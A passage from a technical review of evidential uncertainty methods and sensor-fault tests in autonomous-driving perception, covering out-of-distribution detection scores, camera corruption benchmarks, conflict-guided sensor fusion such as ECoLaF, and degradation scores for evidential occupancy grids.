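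Yu and colleagues also propose an improved version, which changes the loss to put more weight on cells that the network classifies badly and multiplies each cell's loss by 1 + 64u, where u is the ignorance from the previous training step. A cell with no evidence therefore counts 65 times as much as one with unlimited evidence. This is meant to reduce false alarms on ordinary cells next to an unfamiliar object. The improved version reached 0.93 on nuScenes with both network designs, and 0.96 and 0.98 on CARLA.

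### What a score of 0.93 means on the road

Motorcycles occupied about 0.02% of the cells in the nuScenes test frames, or about eight of the 40,000 cells in an average map. To detect 95% of them, the improved version with LSS would also have to flag 21.9% of the ordinary cells, which is about 8,800 false alarms per map. The standard network without stand-ins would produce about 31,600.

A second score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), accounts for this imbalance. Precision is the share of flagged cells that are unfamiliar, and AUPR averages it over thresholds. Guessing would score 0.0002. The standard evidential network with LSS scored 0.00075 without stand-ins and 0.315 with them, and the improved version scored 0.335. In the last two cases, the cells ranked most uncertain are unfamiliar far more often than chance would predict, but on average about two thirds of the flagged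 cells are still false alarms.

The two scores can also favor different settings. Yu and colleagues tried five settings for the weight of the stand-in term, and the one with the highest AUROC was the worst choice. Raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.1 increased AUROC from 0.80 to 0.86 but reduced AUPR from 0.22 to 0.05. It also made the network worse at its main task, lowering the intersection-over-union for vehicles from 0.36 to 0.26.

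Yu and colleagues list the same settings for two of their experiments but report AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.797, so small differences between methods also warrant some caution.

### Tuning on the failure used in the test

If engineers train a network on stand-ins for unfamiliar input and then test it on the same kind of input, that input is no longer unfamiliar. The test then measures how well the network recognizes the kind of input it was trained on.

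Yu and colleagues avoided the crudest form of this mistake by training and tuning on bicycles and testing on motorcycles. Because bicycles look a lot like motorcycles, they repeated the test with less similar pairs. The CARLA results are especially informative because the stand-ins stayed the same and only the test animal changed, from a deer to a kangaroo.

| Network | Deer, LSS | Kangaroo, LSS | Deer, CVT | Kangaroo, CVT |
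|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no stand-ins | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Improved, with stand-ins | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The standard network, which had seen no animals in training, performed about equally well on deer and kangaroos. So kangaroos don't seem harder to detect in general, and the fall in the second row is probably because they are less like the bears, horses, cows and elephants. False alarms increased more sharply than the AUROC suggests. The improved version with LSS had to flag 18% of ordinary cells to catch 95% of deer cells, and 37% to catch 95% of kangaroo cells. Stand-ins still helped a lot with kangaroos.

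Tests of sensor failure have the same problem if the model was trained on the failure being tested. Suppose engineers blank out the lidar in some training drives, reward high ignorance on those drives, and then test on other drives with a blank lidar. The AUROC will probably be close to 1, but it doesn't show whether ignorance also rises with fog, a tilted lidar or a frozen scan. A fair test would keep at least one whole type of failure out of both training and tuning, and report the score for that type separately.

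### Camera faults

Yu and colleagues also tested on nuScenes-C, which adds eight kinds of corruption to the dataset at three levels of severity. Two, "camera crash" and "frame lost", imitate camera malfunctions. The networks had trained only on clean images. The table gives AUROCs for detecting motorcycles with CVT at the highest severity. All three methods used stand-ins, and the energy score used a loss that made it a little better than in the earlier table.

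| Method | Clean | Lost frames | Snow | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Standard evidential | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Improved evidential | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

When many frames were lost, the improved version was not much better than guessing, and the energy score was no better than guessing. A car with a failing camera would therefore also lose much of its ability to recognize when an object is unfamiliar.

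These numbers compare motorcycle cells with ordinary cells in the same corrupted recordings. They don't measure whether the ignorance rises when a camera fails, which would require comparing corrupted recordings with clean ones. A network that responded correctly to a dead camera could even get a lower score. Suppose the dead camera covers a sixth of the map and the ignorance rises there, as it should. The ordinary cells in that sector may then rank above every motorcycle in the rest of the map, and the AUROC for those motorcycles would be only 5/6, or 0.83, even if the ranking were otherwise perfect.

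To test whether ignorance tracks a fault, researchers would compare the ignorance assigned to the same cells in the same scene before and after the fault. They would also check that it stays low in the sectors the other cameras cover.

### Whole-input failure and local corruption

That comparison also depends on how the software summarizes the map. A controller probably needs one number per sensor, or at most a few, and the obvious choice is the average ignorance. This works when a whole input fails but hides smaller problems. Suppose the normal ignorance is 0.1 in every cell and a fault raises it to 0.7 in the affected cells:

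| Affected area | Average ignorance |
|---|---|
| Whole map | 0.70 |
| One camera out of six | 0.20 |
| Mud on 2% of the map | 0.112 |
| A motorcycle, 8 of 40,000 cells | 0.1001 |

The average would probably vary by more than 0.012 between a quiet road and a busy junction, so the mud would go unnoticed. Using the highest value in the map instead would cause constant false alarms, because at least one of the 40,000 cells is nearly always uncertain, for instance at the edge of a distant car.

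A sensible compromise is to compute one average per camera. If all the mud is on one camera, it covers 12% of that camera's sector and raises the average there to 0.17, which also shows which camera is affected. The drawback is more chances for a false alarm, about six times as many if all six averages use the same false-alarm rate.

Software also has to put the uncertainty in the right place. In a separate experiment on CARLA, Yu and colleagues trained an evidential network to flag unfamiliar animals in camera images, then transferred its uncertainty to the map using the simulator's true positions. The AUPR fell from 47% in the images to 7% on the map. They suggest that the flagged regions were larger than the animals in the images and that perspective stretched them further on the map. A patch of mud could similarly make a large area of distant road look unknown.

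In *Uncertainty-aware Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Kim and Seo (2024) use an evidential network to label off-road terrain such as grass and paved ground. They project the labels onto laser points and combine the points in each three-dimensional map cell with Dempster's rule. To check whether wrongly labeled cells had higher uncertainty than correctly labeled ones, they used a Brier score, where lower is better. On the public dataset RELLIS-3D, their system scored 16.1%, compared with 24.1% for their earlier system, which was about as accurate, and 35.7% for a standard mapping method. The uncertainty was highest at boundaries between types of terrain and far from the sensors, which seems reasonable.

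These tests used ordinary recordings, so they cover errors on difficult terrain but not sensor failures. Before combining the points, the software discards a fixed percentage with the highest uncertainty. This removes a patch of bad data if the patch is small enough. But it could cause problems if a fault affects every point, because the software would still discard only that percentage and pass on the rest.

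### Unfamiliar track layouts

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* compares a random-set network with an ordinary network and a Bayesian one. The task is to predict a racing car's next turn from a camera image of traffic cones. There are seven classes: straight ahead, and easy, medium or hard turns to the left or right. The random-set network belongs to the belief-function family but does not output a Dirichlet distribution. It assigns belief to sets of classes, so a bend of about 60 degrees might get a belief of 0.6 on {left-medium, left-hard}.

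The dataset is small, with 735 images for training and validation and 184 for testing. The team held out another 268 images of randomly placed cones, fallen cones and layouts with several possible directions. The random-set network was the most accurate on the normal test images, at 75.5%, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary network and 56.5% for the Bayesian one. Its entropy also rose clearly on the 268 difficult images, while the ordinary network's entropy was generally lower, which suggests overconfidence.

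This is encouraging, but the entropy also rises on familiar roads. Out of a possible 2.81, it averaged 0.61 on straight sections that the network recognized correctly and 2.45 on hard right turns that it mistook for medium ones. A high value could therefore come from fallen cones or just from a bend close to the boundary between two classes.

The software's entropy calculation makes this worse because it first divides the belief in each set equally among the set's members. A belief of 1 on {left-medium, left-hard} becomes 0.5 for each class, as if the evidence were evenly split between them. The entropy therefore doesn't distinguish a lack of knowledge from data noise, even though the network's output does.

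The difficult images involve both noise and ignorance. A layout with two possible directions would stay ambiguous however many such layouts the network saw in training. Gao and colleagues use the term "dissonance" for uncertainty caused by conflicting information within one input, and note that it can contain elements of both. The mixture does little harm in a racing car that slows down in either case, but a car that must decide whether to distrust its camera needs to distinguish noise from ignorance.

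### Do noise and ignorance change separately?

Researchers could test whether a model separates noise from ignorance by changing one cause at a time. If they replace some of the training labels with random ones, the reported noise should rise and the reported ignorance should hardly change. If they remove most of the training examples of one class, the reported ignorance about that class should rise and the noise should stay about the same.

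For the losses covered by the theorem of Shen and colleagues, the target evidence S on familiar input is fixed, so the ignorance K/S should stay constant in both experiments. Constant ignorance is correct when labels are noisy, but not when examples are missing. The experiments with growing training sets in the previous sections largely agree with the prediction that K/S stays constant.

The variance split gives a different result for noisy labels. Take ten classes and λ = 0.01, and suppose the correct class is always clear. If researchers replace 20% of the labels with wrong ones, spread evenly over the other nine classes, the target values change as follows:

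| | Noise | Ignorance (variance) | Ignorance (K/S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.155 | 0.0014 | 0.09 |
| 20% wrong labels | 0.446 | 0.0041 | 0.09 |

Noise and variance-based ignorance both rise by a factor of 2.9. In the variance split, the noise is always S times the ignorance, where S depends on the network's total evidence. If S is the same for all familiar inputs, the two estimates are perfectly correlated on those inputs, and the second adds no information to the first. Their ratio can change only on inputs where the total evidence changes.

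Blurring images is a less clean test than changing labels. A blurred image of a pedestrian contains less information, so the noise should rise. But if the network trained only on sharp images, the blur is also unfamiliar, so the ignorance should rise too. The noise alone should rise only if the network saw many blurred images in training. Shen and colleagues counted blurred images as unfamiliar in their detection tests, which is reasonable for networks trained on clean photographs.

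In the driving comparison, Yu and colleagues tested the noise estimate on finding misclassified cells and the ignorance estimate on finding unfamiliar objects. The standard evidential network was worse than the alternatives at finding misclassified cells, with an AUROC of 0.82 on nuScenes with LSS, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary network and 0.93 for the ensemble. Even good scores on both tasks would not prove that the estimates are separate, because a single estimate could score well on both.

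A result from medicine also suggests that evidential noise estimates may be weaker than ignorance estimates. *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (2024) found that the noise estimate consistently correlated less with the prediction error than the ignorance estimate did. This would fit Meinert and colleagues' finding that evidential regression can count noise as ignorance, although a radiation dose is very different from a steering angle.

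Two separate estimators may work better than one network that estimates both noise and ignorance. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared noise estimates with the entropy of each image's reference labels, which is zero when all the labels agree. No method stood out in this comparison. But one estimator, based on the Mahalanobis distance (distance from the training data, adjusted for their spread), responded to ignorance and carried no information about noise. Its rank correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier was only 0.15.

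A low correlation alone is not enough, since two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated, but here the distance measure also succeeded at its own task. In a car, each camera and lidar could have its own distance monitor alongside an ordinary network. This setup would be close to the density-based evidential methods and, like them, would miss frozen scans.

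## Tests that remove or corrupt a sensor in a fused perception system

A car with several sensors can still perceive the road after one fails, provided its fusion software stops relying on that sensor. To test this, researchers run recorded or simulated scenes through a trained system with one sensor's data removed or corrupted, and measure how much accuracy drops. Most of these studies report only accuracy, so they don't show whether the system's uncertainty rose.

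The most detailed evidential study is *A Conflict-Guided Evidential Multimodal Fusion for Semantic Segmentation* (Deregnaucourt, Laghmara and colleagues, 2025). Its system, ECoLaF, labels every pixel of a road scene using four kinds of images. ECoLaF discounts each sensor's evidence according to how much it conflicts with evidence from the others, then combines the evidence with Dempster's rule.

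### How ECoLaF sets its discounts

Each sensor has its own network. For every pixel, the network ends in a softmax with one output for each of the K classes and one for Ω, so its outputs form a mass function. The software then compares the mass functions of each pair of sensors. Because masses sum to 1, the formula for their conflict simplifies to:

Conf₁₂ = (K/(K + 1))² · √( ½ [ Σ (m₁(k) − m₂(k))² + (1 − 2/K)(m₁(Ω) − m₂(Ω))² ] )

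where the sum runs over the K classes. This is a distance between mass functions, not the κ of Dempster's rule, so two identical reports have a conflict of zero. A sensor's overall conflict, Conf, is its average conflict with the other sensors, and its reliability is:

α = (1 − Conf²)^½

The software discounts each sensor by its own α and fuses the results with Dempster's rule. None of these steps has anything to train.

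Suppose there are 20 classes and a faulty color camera gives 0.9 to "sky" and 0.1 to Ω for a patch of road. Three working sensors each give 0.9 to "asphalt" and 0.1 to Ω. The camera's conflict is 0.82 and its reliability falls to 0.58, while the other sensors keep a reliability of 0.96. The fused result is 0.995 for asphalt.

With three sensors this confident, the fused result would have been asphalt even without discounting. Discounting changes the result when the faulty sensor is almost certain. If the camera put less than about 0.1% of its belief on asphalt and Ω combined, Dempster's rule alone would choose "sky", because a near-zero mass from one sensor almost rules out a class, whatever the other sensors report. ECoLaF would move about half of that camera's belief to Ω, and the result would be asphalt.

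Finally, the software converts the masses into probabilities by dividing the ignorance mass, m(Ω), among the classes roughly in proportion to their masses. The ignorance mass therefore has no effect on the chosen label, and a controller would have to read it before this step. In the example, the ignorance mass is only 0.002, even though one sensor in four is wrong.

### Accuracy with a sensor blanked out

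Deregnaucourt and colleagues trained each system once with all four sensors working, so the networks had not learned to recognize a blanked-out sensor. They then simulated failures by replacing sensor images with zeros and measured mIoU for all 15 combinations with at least one working sensor.

The team tested ECoLaF on two datasets. MCubeS contains real outdoor scenes with 20 classes, mostly materials such as asphalt and glass. It has color (RGB) images, near-infrared images and two measures of the light's polarization. DeLiVER contains simulated driving scenes with 25 classes and has data from an RGB camera, a depth sensor, a lidar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The main method they compared it with, CMNeXt, combines the sensors' features inside the network instead of fusing separate predictions. They built ECoLaF with two types of network, DeepLabV3+ and Segformer.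 The table gives mIoU in percent.

| System | MCubeS, all sensors | MCubeS, no RGB | MCubeS, average | DeLiVER, all sensors | DeLiVER, no depth | DeLiVER, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 51.54 | 5.05 | 27.20 | 53.01 | 20.54 | 30.94 |
| ECoLaF, DeepLabV3+ | 45.74 | 41.72 | 40.21 | 46.39 | 22.79 | 29.57 |
| Same, no discounting | 46.20 | 21.58 | 30.25 | 46.42 | 1.13 | 24.02 |
| ECoLaF, Segformer | 49.85 | 33.31 | 36.04 | 49.25 | 31.72 | 32.35 |
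| Same, no discounting | 49.28 | 3.36 | 27.14 | 49.81 | 12.67 | 28.18 |

On MCubeS, CMNeXt becomes almost useless without the RGB camera, while the DeepLabV3+ version of ECoLaF loses only four points. Much of this robustness comes from discounting, which lowers the score by at most about half a point when all sensors work.

The averages weight every combination equally, and seven of the 15 have no RGB camera, but real cameras fail far less often. If only the RGB camera could fail, it would have to be out about 14% of the time before the DeepLabV3+ version had a higher expected mIoU than CMNeXt. ECoLaF is therefore less accurate on ordinary drives, when all the sensors work. This doesn't make CMNeXt the safer choice, since a car can't drive on an mIoU of 5% when the camera fails.

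The advantage is much smaller on DeLiVER. The Segformer version is 1.4 points ahead of CMNeXt on average, and the DeepLabV3+ version is behind. Many of the sensor combinations are also uninformative, because the event camera and lidar contribute almost nothing. CMNeXt scores 52.96 with only RGB and depth, and no system scores above 3 with only the event camera or only lidar. The test is therefore weak evidence of how ECoLaF would handle a lidar failure in a car that depends on lidar.

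Tests that zero out images cover only the easiest failure to detect. Deregnaucourt and colleagues show one example with a partly blackened RGB image, in which ECoLaF's labels changed only slightly. They did not test frozen or misaligned sensors. Some of DeLiVER's scenes contain motion blur, wrong exposure or lidar jitter, but the scores combine these with normal scenes.

### Whether the ignorance rose

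The tables do not report the ignorance mass or α. The accuracy suggests that discounting reduced the influence of blank sensors, but without those values it is unclear by how much, or whether the discount stayed small for working sensors.

The most likely explanation for the DeLiVER results without discounting is that the depth network confidently chose one class for the whole blank image. The DeepLabV3+ version scored exactly 1.13 in all seven sensor combinations without depth. With 25 classes, a system would get this score by giving every pixel the same label, if that class covered 28% of the image. If the depth network had instead responded with an ignorance mass near 1, Dempster's rule would have left the decision to the other sensors.

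These versions were also trained without discounting, so another possible explanation is that the depth network dominated training so thoroughly that the other networks learned nothing useful. In that case, part of ECoLaF's benefit could come from forcing every network to learn rather than from detecting the failed sensor. Turning discounting off only at test time would separate the two effects.

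Accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring uncertainty. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) compares fusion rules on normal inputs and on inputs whose sources conflict. The choice of rule made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, but uncertainty under discounted fusion distinguished conflicting inputs from normal ones better than it did under the other rules. The tests used ordinary classification datasets, such as handwritten digits, not driving scenes. The same comparison would be straightforward to run on ECoLaF's blanked-out sensors, since the software already computes α and m(Ω).

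A system could also learn its discounts, but this does not always work. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) computes each source's reliability with a small network that compares that source's evidence with the average. The paper reports that this component made no measurable difference when all sources shared one encoder, the part of the network that extracts features. This is unsurprising, because a fault in a shared encoder would probably affect every source similarly.

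### When the majority is wrong

Like the majority vote in the earlier fog example, ECoLaF can discount the only sensor that is right. This happened with the "human body" class in MCubeS, where only the near-infrared network could detect people by itself. The table gives the intersection-over-union for this class, in percent, with the other sensors blanked out.

| Working sensors | Human body |
|---|---|
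| Any combination without near-infrared | 0 |
| Near-infrared only | 14.3 |
| Near-infrared and RGB | 16.0 |
| Near-infrared and degree of polarization | 21.0 |
| Near-infrared and both polarization images | 16.2 |
| Near-infrared, RGB and degree of polarization | 8.5 |
| All four | 4.8 |

Blanking out the working RGB camera more than triples the score for people, from 4.8 to 16.2. Deregnaucourt and colleagues explain that the other sensors agree in confusing human bodies with other classes. The arithmetic is the same as in the sky-and-asphalt example, except that the sensor with a reliability of 0.58 is now correct. The problem doesn't show in the overall mIoU, which is highest, or nearly so, with all four sensors working.

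The scores are all low, and the test set has only 102 scenes, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. But at night, often only one of a car's sensors can detect a pedestrian. Fusion that discounts a sensor when it disagrees with the others could remove the most important object in the scene.

With two sensors there is no majority, and both get the same α. For example, the camera from the earlier sections assigns 0.8 to occupied, 0.1 to free and 0.1 to Ω, while the wrong lidar assigns 0.9 to free and 0.1 to Ω. ECoLaF's formula gives both a reliability of 0.93. The fused masses are 0.32 for occupied, 0.61 for free and 0.07 for Ω, so the result still favors the lidar's wrong reading.

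The discount is small partly because of the factor (K/(K + 1))², which is 0.91 with 20 classes but only 0.44 with two. With two classes, reliability cannot fall below 0.90, however much the sensors conflict. Anyone using this formula for occupied and free space would need to change that factor.

A silent sensor also counts as conflicting because the formula includes the difference in ignorance between sensors. Suppose there are 20 classes, a camera assigns a mass of 0.9 to one class and 0.1 to Ω, and a dead lidar correctly reports an ignorance mass of 1. The camera's reliability falls to 0.61, and the fused ignorance rises from 0.1 to 0.45. A controller could use this rise as a warning, but it comes from discounting the working camera. Jøsang's degree of conflict does not have this problem.

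When Deregnaucourt and colleagues blank out two sensors, ECoLaF still fuses four mass functions, two of which come from blank images. Their experiments therefore do not cover a system with only two sensors.

In a later thesis from the same group, Deregnaucourt replaces mass functions with belief intervals, which give a lower and an upper bound for each class, and reports further improvement under sensor failures and bad weather. The group's 2026 successor, ReCoLaF, combines the pixel-level conflict with a reliability for each class, according to *ReSUL* (Wang and Qin, 2026). A sensor that has classified people reliably could then keep its influence on that class even when the other sensors disagree with it, which seems a sensible response to the human-body problem.

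*Multimodal information fusion for urban scene understanding* (2016), which used Dempster-Shafer theory to combine three sensors on urban driving data, also described its framework as robust to sensor failures.

### Missing data and corrupted data

A fusion system that is robust to a missing sensor may not be robust to a corrupted one. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (Liao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested five fusion systems on DeLiVER with missing, partly missing and noisy data. None of the five uses belief functions. The table gives mIoU in percent, with noise added to all four sensors at once.

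| System | All working | No depth | No RGB | 25% of depth data missing | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.3 | 22.9 | 51.0 | 47.8 | 35.2 | 2.3 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.9 | 16.2 | 54.9 | 44.4 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| MAGIC | 66.1 | 42.8 | 58.4 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.3 | 41.2 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 33.1 | 8.7 |
| StitchFusion | 68.2 | 33.7 | 55.7 | 47.5 | 24.9 | 9.3 |

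CMNeXt scores 66.3 here with all sensors working but 53.0 in Deregnaucourt and colleagues' test on the same dataset. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable, and ECoLaF cannot be placed in this ranking.

MAGIC and MAGIC++, which choose the most useful sensor for each input, handled the loss of depth best. CMNeXt lost nearly twice as much accuracy as MAGIC when depth was removed, but it was well ahead of MAGIC under low noise. Liao and colleagues attribute CMNeXt's fragility to its reliance on the RGB camera, though their figures show that it relies much more on depth.

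Losing part of a sensor's data can be almost as harmful as losing all of it. MAGIC's score fell to 44.0 when a random quarter of the depth data was missing and to 42.8 when all of it was missing. A fault monitor that only checks whether depth data is arriving would miss most of the damage.

Even low noise harmed every system more than removing the RGB camera did. The test is severe because the noise degrades every sensor, leaving fusion with no reliable input. It resembles a storm more than the failure of a single sensor. A conflict-based method could miss such a fault if the noise pushed all the networks toward the same wrong label.

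Plausible data in the wrong place can do more harm than no data. Wang and Qin tested six systems on MFNet, a set of road scenes recorded with RGB and thermal cameras. They either blanked out the thermal image or shifted it by 16% of its width and 8% of its height. The table gives mIoU in percent.

| System | Clean | Thermal blank | Thermal shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMX-B2 | 58.2 | 43.5 | 37.7 |
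| CMNeXt-B4 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| AMDANet | 57.1 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| PEAFusion-B | 56.4 | 50.5 | 47.4 |
| SpatialSeg | 57.4 | 52.2 | 37.8 |
| ReSUL | 57.4 | 53.8 | 54.6 |

SpatialSeg loses 5 points when the thermal image is blank but nearly 20 when it is shifted. A driver-assistance system built on it would do better to switch off a badly misaligned thermal camera than to use it. Wang and Qin's system, ReSUL, does better still by realigning the image.

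### Robust fusion without belief functions

Most recent work on sensor failure uses learned components instead of belief functions. Much of it concerns detecting objects with cameras and lidar. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections.

Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFUSION*, take the simplest approach by skipping fusion when a sensor is missing and passing on the other sensor's features. They also train the later stages of the network on camera-only and lidar-only data. Compared with the standard BEVFusion system, mAP rose from 1.1% to 20.0% with the lidar missing and from 56.4% to 64.5% with the cameras missing.

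This approach needs a separate way to detect that the sensor is missing. Fog or misalignment doesn't trigger the bypass, because both sensors are still delivering data. Under five types of corruption, the system kept an average of 76.8% of its normal detection score, only slightly more than BEVFusion's 74.9%.

A learned gate can adjust more gradually. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) mix two ways of mapping camera images onto the ground, one guided by lidar and one independent of it. A small network takes the lidar features as input and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for the lidar-guided version. When the lidar failed completely, three standard detectors fell to an mAP of 0. With the new components, they reached 32.8% to 34.7%, about the same as the 32.6% of a separate camera-only detector.

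This study also measured the gate's average weight, which fell from 0.81 with a working lidar to about 0.49 with a dead one, and generally fell as the lidar lost more of its field of view. However, the weights for clean and damaged scans overlapped substantially, so a single threshold would produce false alarms or miss faults. Zhang and colleagues say that the weight is not a calibrated estimate of lidar reliability. The weight also depends only on lidar features, so it would probably miss a frozen scan.

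A quarter of the gate's training samples had an empty point cloud, the same failure used in the test. When Zhang and colleagues left out those samples, mAP after a lidar failure was only 5.2%. ECoLaF had no such training, which is a point in its favor, but the tasks are too different to compare the scores.

Another approach is to train a network to estimate directly how badly an image is damaged. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) corrupts a camera image during training and measures how far its features move from those of the original. A small network learns to predict this distance, d, from the corrupted features alone. The system computes an uncertainty of 1 − exp(−d) and multiplies the camera features by exp(−d) before adding them to the lidar features.

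In an example scene, the uncertainty stayed low under mild distortion and rose under strong distortion and complete camera failure. This is the desired pattern, but it comes from one scene, and the training images included camera failures. The method also estimates uncertainty only for the camera, so it offers no protection against a faulty lidar. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that sensor failures reduced its system's score for identifying objects in the point cloud by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a competing system.

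A system can avoid training on faults by weighting each source by its own confidence. *UNO* (Tian, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) proposed basing fusion on several uncertainty measures to handle damage not seen in training. *ReSMap* (2026) draws road maps from car cameras and satellite images, and weights each source by how confidently it predicts the map. The paper describes the weights as reliable even when the cameras deliver only zeros, a failure absent from training. A blank image shows no lane markings, so low confidence in any particular marking is plausible. ECoLaF's depth network had to assign either a label or ignorance to every pixel, and the DeLiVER scores suggest that it assigned labels.

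Software can try to repair a faulty sensor's data before fusion instead of reducing the sensor's weight. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) adds small correction networks to an existing detector without changing the detector itself. Across 20 types of corruption, average precision for cars rose from 73.7% to 77.0%, and in snow it rose from 34.6% to 54.7%. On another detector and dataset, repair raised mAP from 48.2% to 50.5% when the lidar had a limited field of view, but it did not help when the lidar was completely dead (42.4% before, 42.1% after), because repair needs some remaining signal.

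The size of the correction might also serve as a fault signal, though Thai and colleagues did not test this use. At one stage of the camera network, the correction was about 4% as large as the features on clean images and 16% to 19% as large on noisy ones.

ReSUL computes predictions with both sensors, without the thermal image, without the RGB image and with a realigned thermal image, then learns to choose the one that reduces the error in each region of the scene. Its advantage over the other systems in the table comes partly from training on simulated faults, including displaced thermal images, whereas the SpatialSeg reference trained only on clean data.

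Wang and Qin also used these paths to test whether uncertainty can be used to decide when to exclude a sensor. Their rule was to exclude a sensor if removing it lowered the entropy of the prediction. They then checked whether excluding it reduced the error in each region. The table shows the percentage of regions in which each method led to the right decision.

| Sensor and method | Exclusion helps | Keeping it helps | Average |
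|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, entropy | 38.5 | 94.3 | 66.4 |
| Thermal, ReSUL | 52.9 | 82.1 | 67.5 |
| RGB, entropy | 39.8 | 89.4 | 64.6 |
| RGB, ReSUL | 30.2 | 88.2 | 59.2 |

Random guessing would average 50, so entropy carries some information about which sensor to distrust. However, it missed about 60% of the regions where removing the sensor would have helped. A system trained to predict the benefit of removing a sensor did slightly better for the thermal camera and worse for the RGB camera. The entropy came from an ordinary network, and no comparable test exists for ECoLaF's α.

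## Tests of fault detection in occupancy grids and object tracking

Occupancy grids and object trackers already compare measurements with each other or with predictions, so they can expose a misaligned sensor whose data look normal on their own. Several research groups have built fault monitors on top of them using subjective logic. Unlike evidential networks, most of these monitors count actual observations.

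### From a laser return to a grid cell

An occupancy grid divides the ground around the car into small cells. In an evidential grid, each cell holds a belief in "free", a belief in "occupied" and an ignorance mass. A cell that no sensor has observed has the values (0, 0, 1).

A single laser return is evidence about many grid cells. If it comes from an object 12 meters away, the cells the beam crossed are probably free and the cell at 12 meters is probably occupied. The cells behind it keep their old values because the object hides them. Radar returns work similarly but are noisier. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein, 2019) describes a standard radar model that treats errors in distance and angle as normally distributed, which blurs the boundary between free and occupied cells.

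Suppose each return counts as one observation and the prior weight W is 2. One beam through a cell gives (0.33, 0, 0.67), and five give (0.71, 0, 0.29). If one lidar reports a cell as free nine times and another reports it as occupied nine times, cumulative fusion gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). This cell and an unseen cell both have a 50% probability of being occupied, so a grid that stored only probabilities would store the same value for both.

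Evidential networks can also confuse evenly split evidence with a lack of evidence. Bauer and colleagues trained one to convert radar returns into a grid, with lidar maps as the correct answers. A loss like that of Sensoy and colleagues could describe an unknown cell only as an even split between free and occupied. The network could predict hidden areas reliably, so it produced equal evidence for both answers and output (0.5, 0.5, 0) for free, occupied and unknown, instead of (0, 0, 1). An extra loss term that rewards ignorance on unknown cells was meant to correct this.

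The table shows how four methods labeled occupied cells that were in view, in percent.

| Method | Free | Occupied | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard radar model | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Ordinary classifier | 17 | 71 | 12 |
| Evidential network | 8 | 20 | 72 |
| Evidential network, cautious version | 3 | 2 | 95 |

The ordinary classifier finds the most obstacles but marks 16% of visible free cells as occupied, compared with 3% for the evidential network. The cautious version uses a low estimate of the evidence from repeated dropout runs. It rarely mistakes an obstacle for free space but labels 52% of visible free cells as unknown, which would leave a planner little room to drive.

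### A degradation score for the grid

Schumann, Wodtko and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning*, used an evidential grid to detect misaligned lidars. They simulated a car in CARLA with two lidars on its roof, one meter apart, and combined their data by cumulative fusion. Because that rule lowers the ignorance mass even when sources contradict each other, the software looks for cells with low ignorance and divided belief:

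| Class | Ignorance mass | Probability of occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Above 0.3 | Any |
| Free | Below 0.3 | 0.2 or less |
| Conflicting | Below 0.3 | Between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Occupied | Below 0.3 | 0.8 or more |

The software then enlarges the obstacles, a common way to speed up checking whether the car fits. Where enlarged areas overlap, "occupied" takes priority over "conflicting", and both take priority over "unknown" and "free".

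Finally, the software adds up the conflicting and occupied cells within 15 meters, giving nearby cells more weight. A cell at distance d has the weight g = 1 − d/15, and the degradation score is:

D = Σ g(conflicting cells) / (Σ g(conflicting cells) + Σ g(occupied cells))

For example, 20 occupied cells at 6 meters have a total weight of 12. Ten conflicting cells at 12 meters add a weight of 2, so D is 2/14, or 0.14. At 3 meters, the same ten cells would have a weight of 8 and D would be 0.4.

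Schumann and colleagues rotated one lidar about its vertical axis or shifted it sideways in five simulated environments, three urban and two on a highway. The score rose with the size of the error in all five. They suggest acting when the score exceeds 0.1, first by alerting the driver or a remote monitor, then by stopping or driving to a safe place.

A threshold for a fault alarm looks hard to set, because a large fault can score only slightly higher than no fault. In the parking-lot scene that Schumann and colleagues show in detail, a rotation of five degrees scored only about 0.09, although it shifts an object 15 meters away by 1.3 meters. In another scene, two correctly aligned lidars scored about 0.07, with their resolution cut to a quarter and some beams passing through the gaps in a fence while others hit it. They see the score as a way to check whether a sensor setup suits its surroundings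 before anyone relies on it. The study does not report a false-alarm rate or how soon the score rises.

The formula also suggests how the score would respond to other faults. A dead lidar causes no contradictions, nor does fog that hides the same obstacle from both lidars, so neither should raise the score. A frozen lidar should raise it while the car is moving, because old obstacles would appear in the wrong cells, but not while the car is standing still. On an empty road with no occupied or conflicting cells, the score is 0/0, which is undefined.

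Traffic could cause false alarms, because a cell's belief becomes divided when a car drives into it moments after it was free, even if both lidars are working. Bauer and colleagues mention such conflicts as a useful sign of moving objects.

### Planning around conflicting cells

A conventional grid would treat cells as occupied where the sensors disagree. One common rule combines two sensors' occupancy probabilities as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so readings of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.91, which counts as occupied. This is cautious, but it can close off a road that is wide enough for the vehicle.

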